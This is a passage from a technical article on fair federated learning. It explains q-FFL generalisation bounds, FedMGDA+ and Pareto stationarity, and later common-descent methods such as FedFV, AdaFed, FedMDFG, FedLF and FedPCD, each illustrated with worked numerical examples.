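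Without the assumption of convexity, raising $q$ can make the losses less even. Suppose training on three clients could produce only two models: model A, with losses of 1, 1 and 2, or model B, with losses of 1.75, 1.75 and 0.6. Model A has the lower objective at $q = 0$, 1, 2 and 3. From $q = 4$ on, model B has the lower objective because its largest loss is smaller, but its losses have higher variance (0.29 against 0.22) and lower entropy. If the losses were convex, training would not be limited to A and B, since an equal blend of their parameters would have losses of at most about 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3. These bounds need not hold for neural networks. Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for tilting in generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. As $t$ increases, the variance of the losses never rises and the average loss never falls.

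The other part of the theory concerns new data. Let $L_\lambda(w)$ be the expected loss of model $w$ on fresh examples from a mix of clients with weights $\lambda$, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss on one example. For a given mix, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$L_\lambda(w) \le \lVert \lambda \rVert_r \left(\sum_k F_k(w)^{q+1}\right)^{\frac{1}{q+1}} + C_\lambda + B\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{2n_k}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

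Here $\lVert \lambda \rVert_r = (\sum_k \lambda_k^r)^{1/r}$, with $r$ chosen so that $1/r + 1/(q+1) = 1$. The term $C_\lambda$ is the expected largest gap between true and training loss over all models under consideration. The last term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and it shrinks as clients have more data. Only the first term depends on $q$. A second version of the theorem takes the worst case over all mixes in $\Lambda$, and as $q$ goes to infinity it becomes the result for AFL.

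The first term comes from Hölder's inequality, which bounds a weighted sum of losses by a product of two sizes, and how much it overstates the training loss depends on the mix. With losses of 0.5 and 2:

| Mix of clients | Training loss on that mix | Bound at $q = 0$ | Bound at $q = 1$ | Bound as $q \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 2 |
| 20% first, 80% second | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2 |
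| Second client only | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.06 | 2 |

Each value of $q$ gives the tightest bound for a different mix, so the theorem does not imply that q-FFL generalises better than FedAvg, or that a larger $q$ is safer. Li and colleagues say that deriving the $q$ with the tightest bound is not straightforward, so they train a range of models and compare them instead.

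## Updating only in directions that help every participant: FedMGDA+

Under q-FFL, a step that helps a badly served client can raise another client's loss in the same round. In *Federated Learning Meets Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022), the journal version of their FedMGDA+ paper, Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues argue that fairness largely determines whether clients are willing to take part, and that a client whose loss rises so that the average can fall has a reason to leave. They therefore want fairness during training as well as at the end, so no round should make the model worse for any client that took part in it. As far as they know, no earlier algorithm gave clients this incentive to take part.

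FedMGDA+ also computes the client weights in each round instead of fixing them beforehand. It uses only the clients' updates, whereas q-FFL takes its weights from the losses that clients report.

### Pareto optimality and Pareto stationarity

Any two models can be ranked by a single loss, but many pairs cannot be ranked when each client's loss is a separate objective. One model dominates another if no client's loss is higher under it and at least one client's loss is lower. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, so any change that lowers one client's loss raises another's. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no other model lowers every client's loss.

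The opening section compared two ten-client models, one very uneven and one perfectly even. Neither dominates the other, and both may be Pareto optimal. There are usually infinitely many Pareto-optimal models, and Hu and colleagues point out that, without some further preference, they all count as equally good.

With neural networks it is hard to find a Pareto-optimal model, or to recognise one. Hu and colleagues settle for a condition on the gradients. A model $w$ is Pareto-stationary if there are weights $\lambda_k \ge 0$ that add up to 1 such that

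$$\sum_{k=1}^m \lambda_k \nabla F_k(w) = 0$$

No common descent direction exists at such a model. Along a common descent direction, every client's loss would have a negative slope, so any weighted average of the slopes would also be negative. But the equation makes one of these averages zero.

Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary. Hu and colleagues and *AdaFed* (2024), a later method of the same kind, both credit this result to Hiroaki Mukai's 1980 work. If all the losses are convex, a Pareto-stationary model is also weakly Pareto optimal. Without convexity it may be a poor model, since one client with a zero gradient is enough to satisfy the equation, however badly the model performs for the other clients.

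FedAvg and q-FFL also stop at Pareto-stationary models. The FedAvg gradient is a weighted average of client gradients, so wherever it is zero, the fixed weights $p_k$ satisfy the equation for Pareto stationarity. The same holds for q-FFL with the weights $p_k F_k^q$, divided by their sum. FedMGDA+ differs in that each step is meant to lower the loss of every participant.

Minimizing a weighted sum of client losses with fixed weights can miss some Pareto-optimal models when the losses are not convex. Suppose training could produce three models, with losses for two clients of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is Pareto optimal, but no fixed weights would select it, because its weighted loss is 0.6 for any weights that sum to 1, while one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less.

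### From AFL to the shortest vector

Hu and colleagues adapt the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which they trace to Mukai's 1980 paper and which several researchers found independently. Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, gave a version that needs no weights for the objectives and becomes ordinary steepest descent when there is only one objective. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, named the algorithm and proved that it converges to a Pareto-stationary point.

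Hu and colleagues derive it from AFL, which minimises the loss of the worst-off client. They make one change, which is to subtract from each client's loss its value under the current model $w^t$:

$$w^{t+1} = \arg\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k \left(F_k(w) - F_k(w^t)\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ ranges over all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The solution to the new problem is the model whose smallest improvement is as large as possible. If a client adds a constant to its loss, the constant cancels.

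This problem is still too hard to solve exactly, so the next move replaces each loss with a simpler upper bound. Write $g_k$ for $\nabla F_k(w^t)$. If no client's gradient changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, and the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, then

$$F_k(w) \le F_k(w^t) + g_k \cdot (w - w^t) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$$

Substituting the bound removes the loss values altogether and leaves

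$$\min_w \max_\lambda \; \sum_k \lambda_k \, g_k \cdot (w - w^t) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert w - w^t\rVert^2$$

The expression is convex in $w$ and linear in $\lambda$, so the minimum and the maximum can change places without changing the answer. This gives the dual problem, in which one first fixes $\lambda$ and minimises over $w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w - w^t = -\eta\sum_k \lambda_k g_k$, and putting this back into the expression gives

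$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k g_k \Big\rVert^2$$

The remaining task is to maximise this over $\lambda$, which means making the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible. The update is

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta\, d, \qquad d = \sum_k \lambda_k^* g_k, \qquad \lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda \Big\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k g_k \Big\rVert^2$$

The convex hull of the gradients is the set of all their weighted averages. If the gradients are drawn as arrows from the origin, the hull of two is the line segment between their tips, and the hull of three is the triangle their tips form. The direction $d$ is the point of the hull nearest the origin.

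### Why the shortest vector is a common descent direction

Take any client's gradient $g_k$ and move a little way from $d$ towards it. Every point on the way is also a weighted average of gradients, so none of them can be shorter than $d$. For $0 < s \le 1$,

$$\lVert d + s(g_k - d)\rVert^2 - \lVert d \rVert^2 = 2s\, d\cdot(g_k - d) + s^2 \lVert g_k - d\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Dividing by $s$ and letting $s$ shrink to zero gives $d \cdot g_k \ge \lVert d\rVert^2$. If $d$ is not zero, it therefore has a positive inner product with every client's gradient, so a small enough step against $d$ lowers every client's loss. By the upper bound above, a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/L$ is small enough, and each loss falls by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2$. If $d$ is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary.

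If a client has positive weight, the inner product of its gradient with $d$ is exactly $\lVert d\rVert^2$. The weighted average of the inner products is $d \cdot d$, so if one were larger, another would have to be smaller, which the inequality rules out. *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization*, a paper on engineering design, also mentions that these inner products, the slopes along $d$, are often equal by construction. For a small step, MGDA therefore lowers the losses of all clients with positive weight by about the same amount. A client with a loss of 2 gains about as much as a client with a loss of 0.5, so the gap between them stays about the same, whereas AFL aims to make the losses equal.

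### A worked example

Suppose two clients have gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. Their plain average is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Its inner product with $g_1$ is $-0.5$, so a small step against the average raises client 1's loss by 0.5 per unit of step size. Its inner product with $g_2$ is 1.5, so the same step lowers client 2's loss by 1.5 per unit of step size.

MGDA looks for the weight $\lambda$ on client 1 that makes the average shortest:

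$$\lVert \lambda g_1 + (1-\lambda) g_2 \rVert^2 = (3\lambda - 2)^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 = 10\lambda^2 - 14\lambda + 5$$

The minimum is at $\lambda = 0.7$, so the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the direction is $0.7\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(-2,1) = (0.1, 0.3)$. Its inner product with each gradient is 0.1, so both losses fall at the same rate.

The total of the two losses falls by 0.2 per unit of step size, compared with 1.0 for the plain average. Part of the difference is that the direction is short. The plain average has a length of 0.71 and the MGDA direction a length of 0.32. It gets shorter as the clients' gradients come closer to pointing in opposite ways, as the next table shows for $g_1 = (1,0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, y)$:

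| $y$ | Angle between the gradients | Weight on client 1 | Length of $d$ | Fall in each loss per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135° | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 153° | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 166° | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 177° | 0.67 | 0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 0 | 180° | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

At $y = 0.1$ a common descent direction still exists, but it is nearly useless. A step against the plain average gradient would lower client 2's loss by about 1.0 per unit of step size and raise client 1's by 0.5. Hu and colleagues reject that trade on principle, which in effect gives every participant a veto. Someone who thinks a large gain for one client can justify a small harm to another will see this veto as the method's main fault.

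Client 1 has the shorter gradient and gets the larger weight, because the shortest weighted average lies closer to the shorter gradient. A short gradient often belongs to a client that the model already serves well, so plain MGDA can give the most influence to the clients that need it least, whereas q-FFL gives more weight to clients with higher losses.

### One round of FedMGDA+

FedMGDA+ adapts MGDA to federated learning. A round runs like this:

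1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients, 10% by default in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and sends them the current model $w^t$.
2. Each selected client trains locally, as in FedAvg, and ends at $\bar w_k$. It returns $u_k = w^t - \bar w_k$, which takes the place of the gradient.
3. The server normalises each update to unit length: $\bar u_k = u_k / \lVert u_k \rVert$.
4. The server finds the weights that make the average of the normalised updates shortest, but it keeps each weight within $\epsilon$ of a starting value $\lambda_k^0$, such as equal weights:
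$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda \Big\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k \bar u_k \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\lambda_k - \lambda_k^0| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } k$$
5. The server takes the step $w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta_t \sum_k \lambda_k^* \bar u_k$.

Normalising stops a client from gaining influence by multiplying its loss, and so its update, by a large number. It also removes plain MGDA's bias towards short gradients. The combined direction $d$ is still a common descent direction when the updates are true gradients and $\epsilon$ doesn't bind, because changing a gradient's length doesn't change the sign of its inner product with $d$. With two participants and equal starting weights, each gets a weight of 0.5, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint. In the worked example, client 2's loss would then fall 2.2 times as fast as client 1's,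 because its gradient is 2.2 times as long.

The drawback is that the updates no longer get shorter as training nears its end. If the participants' updates all point the same way, the combined direction has length 1 no matter how close the model is to a good one, so the server has to reduce its step size $\eta_t$. Hu and colleagues reduce it by a constant factor every 100 rounds.

The limit $\epsilon$ sets how far the weights can move from their starting values $\lambda^0$. At $\epsilon = 0$ they stay fixed, which gives FedAvg, or FedAvg on normalised updates if step 3 is used. At $\epsilon = 1$ they are unrestricted, which gives full MGDA. Values in between cap each client's weight. For example, with ten participants, equal starting weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$, no client's weight can exceed 0.2.

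Hu and colleagues present an intermediate $\epsilon$ as a balance between average performance and fairness. It can also cost the method its main property. Suppose that three clients return updates that are already of unit length and equal to their gradients, $(1, 0)$ from clients 1 and 2 and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ from client 3, and that the starting weights are equal:

| $\epsilon$ | Weight on client 3 | Direction | Losses of clients 1 and 2 | Loss of client 3 |
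|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | (0.40, 0.20) | fall by 0.40 | rises by 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | (0.22, 0.26) | fall by 0.22 | rises by 0.02 |
| 0.17 or more | 0.50 | (0.10, 0.30) | fall by 0.10 | falls by 0.10 |

The changes are per unit of step size. Client 3's loss starts to fall only when $\epsilon$ passes about 0.11. With no restriction, clients 1 and 2 share a weight of 0.5. A single client with their gradient would get the same weight, because a second copy of a gradient does not change the convex hull. Unlike equal weighting, full MGDA therefore gives the most common kind of client no extra weight for being common.

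The server can find the weights by solving a small quadratic programme, a standard type of problem, using the inner products between the updates. Hu and colleagues found that this added almost nothing to the running time. However, the server must see each client's update separately. q-FedAvg needs only two sums over the clients, so it can work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only sums to the server.

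The FedMGDA+ paper also lists having fewer settings to tune as an advantage of the method, but its own search does not support this. The search covered 28 combinations of step size and decay for FedMGDA+, not counting $\epsilon$, and 24 combinations of $q$ and $L$ for q-FedAvg.

### What Hu and colleagues prove

There are three convergence theorems, all of which concern the approach to Pareto-stationary models.

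The most general one covers random sampling of clients and does not need convex losses. It assumes that each client's gradient has length at most $M$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Each selected client takes a single local step, on its whole dataset. Let $d_t$ be the shortest vector that the gradients of all the clients would give in round $t$, let $\hat d_t$ be the one that the server gets from the sampled clients, and let $\sigma_t^2$ be the expected squared distance between them. If the step sizes satisfy

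$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \sigma_t \eta_t < \infty,$$

then the smallest expected value of $\lVert d_t \rVert^2$ over the rounds so far goes to zero. In other words, the training run passes arbitrarily close to Pareto-stationary models.

The proof sums the guaranteed decreases in one client's loss over all rounds. Each round lowers the loss by at least $\eta_t(1 - L\eta_t)\lVert d_t\rVert^2$, minus an error that grows with the distance between $\hat d_t$ and $d_t$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so $\lVert d_t \rVert$ cannot stay large forever.

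The condition on $\sigma_t$ is demanding. If $\sigma_t$ stayed above some positive number, the second sum would be infinite whenever the first is, and no step sizes could satisfy both conditions. So in at least some rounds, the sampled clients must give nearly the same direction as all the clients would. That holds if every client takes part. If only one client in ten does and the clients' data are very different, there is no reason to expect it, and Hu and colleagues say that the rate depends on how quickly this term diminishes, "if at all".

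A companion theorem allows any number of local steps but requires exact gradients instead of small random batches. The server's step size and the clients' local learning rate must both shrink to zero, but the server's step sizes must sum to infinity. The weights that the server computes must also approach those that the true gradients would give. Hu and colleagues suggest using the limit $\epsilon$ to bound the difference between these two sets of weights. Shrinking $\epsilon$ to zero would eliminate the difference, but it would also make the weights fixed.

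For convex losses there is a rate. Clients again take a single local step, each gradient has length at most $M$, and every round must include a client whose loss is strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction) and whose weight stays above some positive bound. With $\eta_t = 2/(c(t+2))$, where the constant $c$ depends on that curvature and weight,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w^t - w_*^t\rVert^2 \le \frac{4M^2}{c^2(t+3)}$$

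where $w_*^t$ is the Pareto-stationary model nearest to $w^t$. The distance also goes to zero with probability 1. The proof follows Mercier, Poirion and Désidéri (2018), in *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm*, who extended MGDA to objectives that one can only sample.

In their 2020 proof, Hu and colleagues assume without proof that moving from $w^t$ to the nearest Pareto-stationary model would raise no client's loss. Convexity does not guarantee this. For example, suppose a model has two parameters $x$ and $y$, and the client losses are $\frac12(x^2 + 10y^2)$ and $\frac12((x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2)$. The Pareto-stationary model nearest to $(-0.02, 0.1)$ is $(0, 0)$, and moving there raises the second client's loss from 0.93 to 1. As written, the proof needs an extra assumption that the move raises no client's loss.

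The 2020 proofs also cover raw gradients and unrestricted weights, not normalised updates and weights limited by $\epsilon$. Hu and colleagues state that the results carry over to normalised updates as long as the original updates' lengths stay above some positive bound.

The theory is stronger for plain MGDA with exact gradients from every objective. *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* (Fliege, Vaz and Vicente, 2018) shows that it converges as fast as gradient descent on a single loss. After $k$ steps, the shortest direction so far has length at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$, even if the objectives are not convex. The algorithm chooses each step size by halving it until every objective has fallen enough. In federated learning, each halving would require another exchange of messages with the clients.

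### Whom the guarantee covers

In their survey *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning*, Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025) say that FedMGDA+ guarantees that no client's performance suffers from taking part in a round. This is strictly true only if the updates are true gradients, the step is small and $\epsilon$ is large enough. Even then, the guarantee covers only a single round and the clients in it.

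A third client shows how much this leaves open. Add $g_3 = (0, -1)$ to the gradients of the worked example. The weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 make the average of the three zero, so the model is Pareto-stationary and full MGDA on all three clients would not move it. Now suppose the server samples two clients per round. The table gives the change in each client's loss per unit of step size, for steps so small that the gradients stay the same:

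| Participants | Direction | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (−0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum of the three rounds | | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

Each round helps its two participants and harms the absent client. Client 2 takes part in two of the three rounds but ends up worse off than at the start.

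The guarantee therefore protects clients more the more often they participate. If ten hospitals join every round and the other conditions hold, none of them ever ends a round with a higher training loss than it began with. A phone that takes part once in thousands of rounds is covered only for that round. Clients still have some incentive to participate, since absent clients have no protection, but it is much weaker than the wording "never sacrifices any participating objective" suggests.

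Noise weakens the guarantee even for participants. Hu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients that each held 400 training images from at most five classes. In each round, they measured the share of the ten participants whose training loss did not rise. FedMGDA+ had a higher share than the other algorithms. Its share stayed below 100% when clients used batches of ten images, which meant 40 local steps per round. When each client took a single step on all its images, the share approached 100% as the server's step size shrank.

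The FedMGDA+ paper attributes the shortfall to noise in the small batches. Changing the batch size also changed the number of local steps from 40 to one, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. As with q-FedAvg, an update after several steps is no longer the gradient at $w^t$, so a direction that agrees with the update may not agree with the gradient. The theorem for several local steps avoids this by letting the local learning rate shrink to zero, but the experiments used a constant rate.

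### Where training stops

A common descent direction does not necessarily make the clients' losses more even, so a model can become Pareto-stationary while they are still very uneven. In an example that Mohri and colleagues used for AFL, the first client always has label 1, the second has label 1 half the time, and the model is a single probability for label 1. The first client's loss is lowest at a probability of 100% and the second's at 50%. Between the two, any change that helps one client harms the other, so every such model is Pareto optimal.

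If both clients take part in every round, MGDA's final model depends on where it starts. Starting from 20%, it raises the probability to 50%, where the two losses are equal, and stops. Starting from 90%, it never moves, and the losses stay at 0.11 and 1.20. FedAvg, q-FFL and AFL each have an objective that ranks the models in between, so each method ends at its own model from either starting point.

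Hu and colleagues suggest influencing the outcome by training from several random starting points and choosing among the resulting models, or by adding constraints on the weights that encode a preference. They concede that these techniques become less effective with many clients or limited communication. They also propose running FedMGDA+ after another algorithm, such as q-FedAvg, to improve its model further while preserving every participant's gains. This seems the most promising use of the method, since q-FFL can set how the losses are divided and MGDA can then make any remaining improvements that harm no participant.

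Training can also stop early when clients outnumber parameters. With more gradients than dimensions, some combination of them adds up to zero. If that combination needs no negative weights, the model is Pareto stationary and MGDA makes no further progress. Hu and colleagues conclude that this always happens within a single iteration, but the combination may need negative weights, which MGDA does not allow. For example, if a model has one parameter and every client's gradient is positive, lowering the parameter still helps everyone. Désidéri's 2012 analysis avoids the problem by assuming no more objectives than variables.

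Hu and colleagues' remedy is to sample clients, since a small group is more likely to have a common descent direction, and different groups keep the model moving. With ten participants and a neural network of many thousands of parameters, the number of participants is not a concern anyway. But when all the clients together have no common descent direction, a step that helps every sampled client raises the loss of some client who was not sampled, or at best leaves it unchanged to first order.

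## Later methods built on a common descent direction

Later researchers kept the common descent direction but tried to fix three faults in FedMGDA+. Its weights depend only on the clients' updates, so a client with a high loss doesn't necessarily improve faster than one with a low loss. It avoids directions that would increase any participating client's loss, which can lower average accuracy. It also doesn't account for clients absent from the round.

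For comparison, this example uses the same two clients as the previous section. They have equal weight, gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$, and losses of 0.5 and 2. The server again moves the model against the direction it computes.

### FedFV: removing conflicts before averaging

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, trace unequal accuracy to conflicts between clients whose gradients differ greatly in length. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, and the longer one then dominates the average. Their method, FedFV, removes the conflicts first:

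1. Clients send their updates and their training losses, and the server sorts the updates from lowest loss to highest.
2. The server compares each update $g_i$ with the others in that order. Whenever $g_i$ conflicts with some $g_j$, it removes the conflicting part, which leaves the two perpendicular:
$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j$$
3. The server averages the modified updates, corrects the average for absent clients, and scales it to the length of the plain average.

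The order matters because later corrections can partly undo earlier ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the later an update serves as $g_j$, the smaller the bound on its remaining conflict with the average, so they put the clients with the highest losses last. The server can also leave the updates of some high-loss clients unmodified. If it leaves every client's update unmodified and skips the correction for absent clients, the result is FedAvg.

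In the example, $g_1$ becomes $(0.2, 0.4)$, $g_2$ becomes $(0, 1)$, and their average is $(0.1, 0.7)$. Client 1's loss falls by 0.1 per unit of step size and client 2's by 0.5.

FedFV partly addresses the complaint about average accuracy, because it takes the plain average of clients that don't conflict, whereas FedMGDA+ may reweight them anyway. However, its guarantee is weaker. *FedMDFG* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that FedFV can still raise a client's loss when there are more than two clients. Removing a conflict with one client can bring back a conflict with an earlier one.

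### Faster progress for clients with higher losses

The method in *AdaFed* makes each participant's loss fall at a rate proportional to $F_k^\gamma$, where the operator chooses $\gamma > 0$. The server therefore needs the losses as well as the updates. It first turns the updates, one after another, into perpendicular vectors:

$$\tilde g_1 = \frac{g_1}{F_1^\gamma}, \qquad \tilde g_k = \frac{g_k - \sum_{i<k} c_{ki}\,\tilde g_i}{F_k^\gamma - \sum_{i<k} c_{ki}}, \qquad c_{ki} = \frac{g_k\cdot\tilde g_i}{\lVert\tilde g_i\rVert^2}$$

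It then takes their shortest weighted average $d$. Because the vectors are perpendicular, there is a formula for this, with each weight proportional to $1/\lVert\tilde g_k\rVert^2$, and the server doesn't have to solve a quadratic programme. The denominators above are what make the rates come out as intended:

$$g_k \cdot d = \frac{F_k^\gamma}{\sum_i 1/\lVert \tilde g_i\rVert^2}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the example gives $\tilde g_1 = (2, 0)$, $\tilde g_2 = (0, 1/3)$ and $d \approx (0.05, 0.32)$. The losses fall by 0.05 and 0.22 per unit of step size, a ratio of four, which is also the ratio of the losses.

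Fixing the ratio exactly can slow progress when the clients' gradients point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, and the losses are 2 and 0.5. A step against the plain average lowers both losses by about 1 per unit of step size. But the only directions that change client 1's loss four times as fast as client 2's lie on a line almost perpendicular to both gradients. At the same length as the plain average, AdaFed's direction lowers the losses by only 0.13 and 0.03 per unit of step size. *AdaFed* also proves that no participating client's loss rises if the step size is at most $2/L$ times the smallest $F_k^\gamma$, so this guarantee requires very small steps when even one client has a loss near zero.

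FedMDFG, by Pan, Wang and colleagues, adds an objective to MGDA only when the clients' losses are too uneven. It measures unevenness by the angle between the vector of losses and a vector of ones, which is 0° for equal losses and 31° for losses of 0.5 and 2. The server adds the objective if this angle exceeds a tolerance or if a client's loss is above a reference value based on that client's past losses. Lowering the objective reduces the angle.

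Pan and colleagues state that at any model that is not Pareto-stationary, some direction lowers every loss and narrows the angle. This can't hold in general. If two clients have identical gradients, a small step lowers both losses by the same amount, and going from 0.5 and 2 to 0.4 and 1.9 widens the angle from 31° to 33°.

Unlike FedMGDA+, FedMDFG also checks the step size. The server sends the direction once and then proposes step sizes, each a single number. The clients try each step and report their losses, and the server halves the step until every participant's loss has fallen enough. If no step in the search range passes, the server uses one that lowers the sum of the losses or, if none does, the one with the lowest sum. This fallback does not guarantee that every client's loss falls.

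Pan, Li and colleagues, in *FedLF* (2024), criticise FedMDFG's extra objective because it changes from round to round and can push the losses apart when they are already close. They replace it with a fixed one, the negative cosine of the same angle:

$$P(w) = -\frac{\sum_k F_k(w)}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{\sum_k F_k(w)^2}}$$

$P$ equals $-1$ when all losses are equal and is higher otherwise. Identical gradients remain a problem because lowering both losses equally raises $P$.

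FedLF also works layer by layer. The early layers of a neural network pick out local features and the later ones global features, and a direction that lowers a client's overall loss may still conflict with its update in one layer. The server therefore splits every update into layers, runs MGDA on each layer with the matching part of $P$'s gradient, and joins the results. This is stricter than requiring each loss to fall, because it rules out directions with such conflicts. In a layer with fewer parameters than participants, MGDA may find no common direction, and the server then merges that layer with its neighbour.

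### Putting the average first

AdaFed, FedMDFG and FedLF put more emphasis on high losses but don't protect the average. FedMC+, from *Multi-objective federated learning* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2025), makes the average loss the primary objective. As a secondary objective, the server reduces the combined gradient's conflict with the clients' gradients by solving a convex optimisation problem. Some conflict can remain, so a client can still end up worse off. Hartmann and colleagues note that FedMC+ may sacrifice an outlier for the benefit of the system, which is bad for an honest outlier but could help against a malicious client.

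Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *FedPCD*, also start from the average but turn each client's progress into a hard requirement. Their server looks for the direction closest to the FedAvg update that still gives every client a minimum of progress. Write $v = \sum_k p_k u_k$ for the average of the participants' updates, with the weights adjusted to add up to 1. Let $\bar v$ and $\bar u_k$ be $v$ and $u_k$ scaled to length 1. The server solves

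$$d^* = \arg\min_d \tfrac12 \lVert d - \bar v\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar u_k\cdot d \ge \tau \;\text{ for every participant } k$$

and moves the model against $d^*$, rescaled to the length of $v$. The parameter $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets the minimum, and Irshaid and colleagues tested values from 0.005 to 0.1. The solution has the form

$$d^* = \bar v + \sum_k \mu_k \bar u_k, \qquad \mu_k \ge 0,$$

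where $\mu_k$ is zero for any client that gets more than its minimum. If the plain average already gives every client enough, all the $\mu_k$ are zero and the step is the same as FedAvg's. Otherwise the server adds just enough of the neglected clients' updates.

For the two clients and $\tau = 0.1$, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The average is $v = (-0.5, 0.5)$, so $\bar v = (-0.71, 0.71)$. The scaled updates are $\bar u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\bar u_2 = (-0.89, 0.45)$.
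2. The inner products of $\bar v$ with them are $-0.71$ and $0.95$. Client 2 has more than its minimum, but client 1 falls short by 0.81.
3. The server adds $0.81\,\bar u_1$, which gives $d^* = (0.10, 0.71)$.
4. Client 2's inner product with $d^*$ is 0.23, still above 0.1, so no further correction is necessary.
5. Rescaling to the length of $v$ gives $(0.10, 0.70)$. Client 1's loss falls by 0.10 per unit of step size and client 2's by 0.50.

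Raising $\tau$ moves the direction further from the average. From $\tau \approx 0.17$ on, both clients get exactly their minimum, and the direction stays halfway between the two scaled updates, which is the direction of FedMGDA+ with equal starting weights. For two conflicting clients, raising $\tau$ therefore moves the method from FedAvg with minimal protection to FedMGDA+.

The next table gives the change in each loss per unit of step size, with every direction scaled to the length of the plain average. This scaling is part of FedFV and FedPCD, but it is applied to AdaFed and the MGDA variants only to make the comparison fair.

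| Method | Direction | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Fall in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | (−0.50, 0.50) | +0.50 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
| FedPCD, $\tau = 0.02$ | (0.02, 0.71) | −0.02 | −0.67 | 0.69 |
| FedPCD, $\tau = 0.1$ | (0.10, 0.70) | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| FedFV | (0.10, 0.70) | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| AdaFed, $\gamma = 1$ | (0.12, 0.70) | −0.12 | −0.47 | 0.58 |
| FedMGDA+, unrestricted weights | (0.16, 0.69) | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0.53 |
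| MGDA | (0.22, 0.67) | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.45 |

In this example, if no client's loss is allowed to rise, the sum of the losses can fall by at most about 0.7 per unit of step size, compared with 1.0 for FedAvg. FedPCD with a small $\tau$ comes close to 0.7, but client 1's loss barely falls.

Irshaid and colleagues also compare FedPCD with CRAFT, another 2026 method, which corrects a reference direction until each client's progress equals a set value. FedPCD's minimum is easier to satisfy than an exact value. For example, if three clients have scaled updates $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, the direction $(\tau, \tau)$ gives all of them at least $\tau$. No direction gives all three exactly $\tau$, because only $(\tau, \tau)$ does so for the first two, and it gives the third about $1.4\tau$. AdaFed also fixes exact rates, which is why it has trouble with clients that nearly agree.

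### Where FedPCD's protection ends

FedPCD's problem has a solution exactly when the clients' updates have a common descent direction, because $d$ can have any length and such a direction can be scaled up until it meets any required minimum. If two updates point in exactly opposite directions, no such direction exists. FedMGDA+ stops at such a point, but the published FedPCD algorithm has no step for this case.

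Updates that are almost opposite cause a different problem. If $g_2$ were $(-2, 0.1)$, the FedPCD direction at $\tau = 0.1$ would be about $(0.013, 0.50)$. Per unit of step size, the model would move half a unit sideways and lower the losses by only 0.013 and 0.025. MGDA's steps shorten as the conflict grows, but FedPCD's rescaling keeps them long, and curvature over a long step can easily outweigh such small gains. If the gradients change by at most 1 per unit of distance, client 1's loss is certain to fall only for step sizes below about 0.1. Irshaid and colleagues acknowledge that their protection applies to the update's direction and does not guarantee that every client's loss falls in every round.

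Their convergence theorem assumes that all clients take part in every round and compute exact gradients, that the problem always has a solution, and that the cosine between the direction and each client's update never drops below some fixed positive number. Under these conditions, every client's gradient goes to zero. This is stronger than Pareto stationarity, where nonzero gradients may cancel, but it is possible only if some model is stationary for all clients at once. No such model exists in the AFL example, where one client's loss is lowest at a probability of 100% and the other's at 50%. Irshaid and colleagues call the cosine condition a substantive restriction and do not claim that it holds for arbitrary clients.

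### Remembering absent clients

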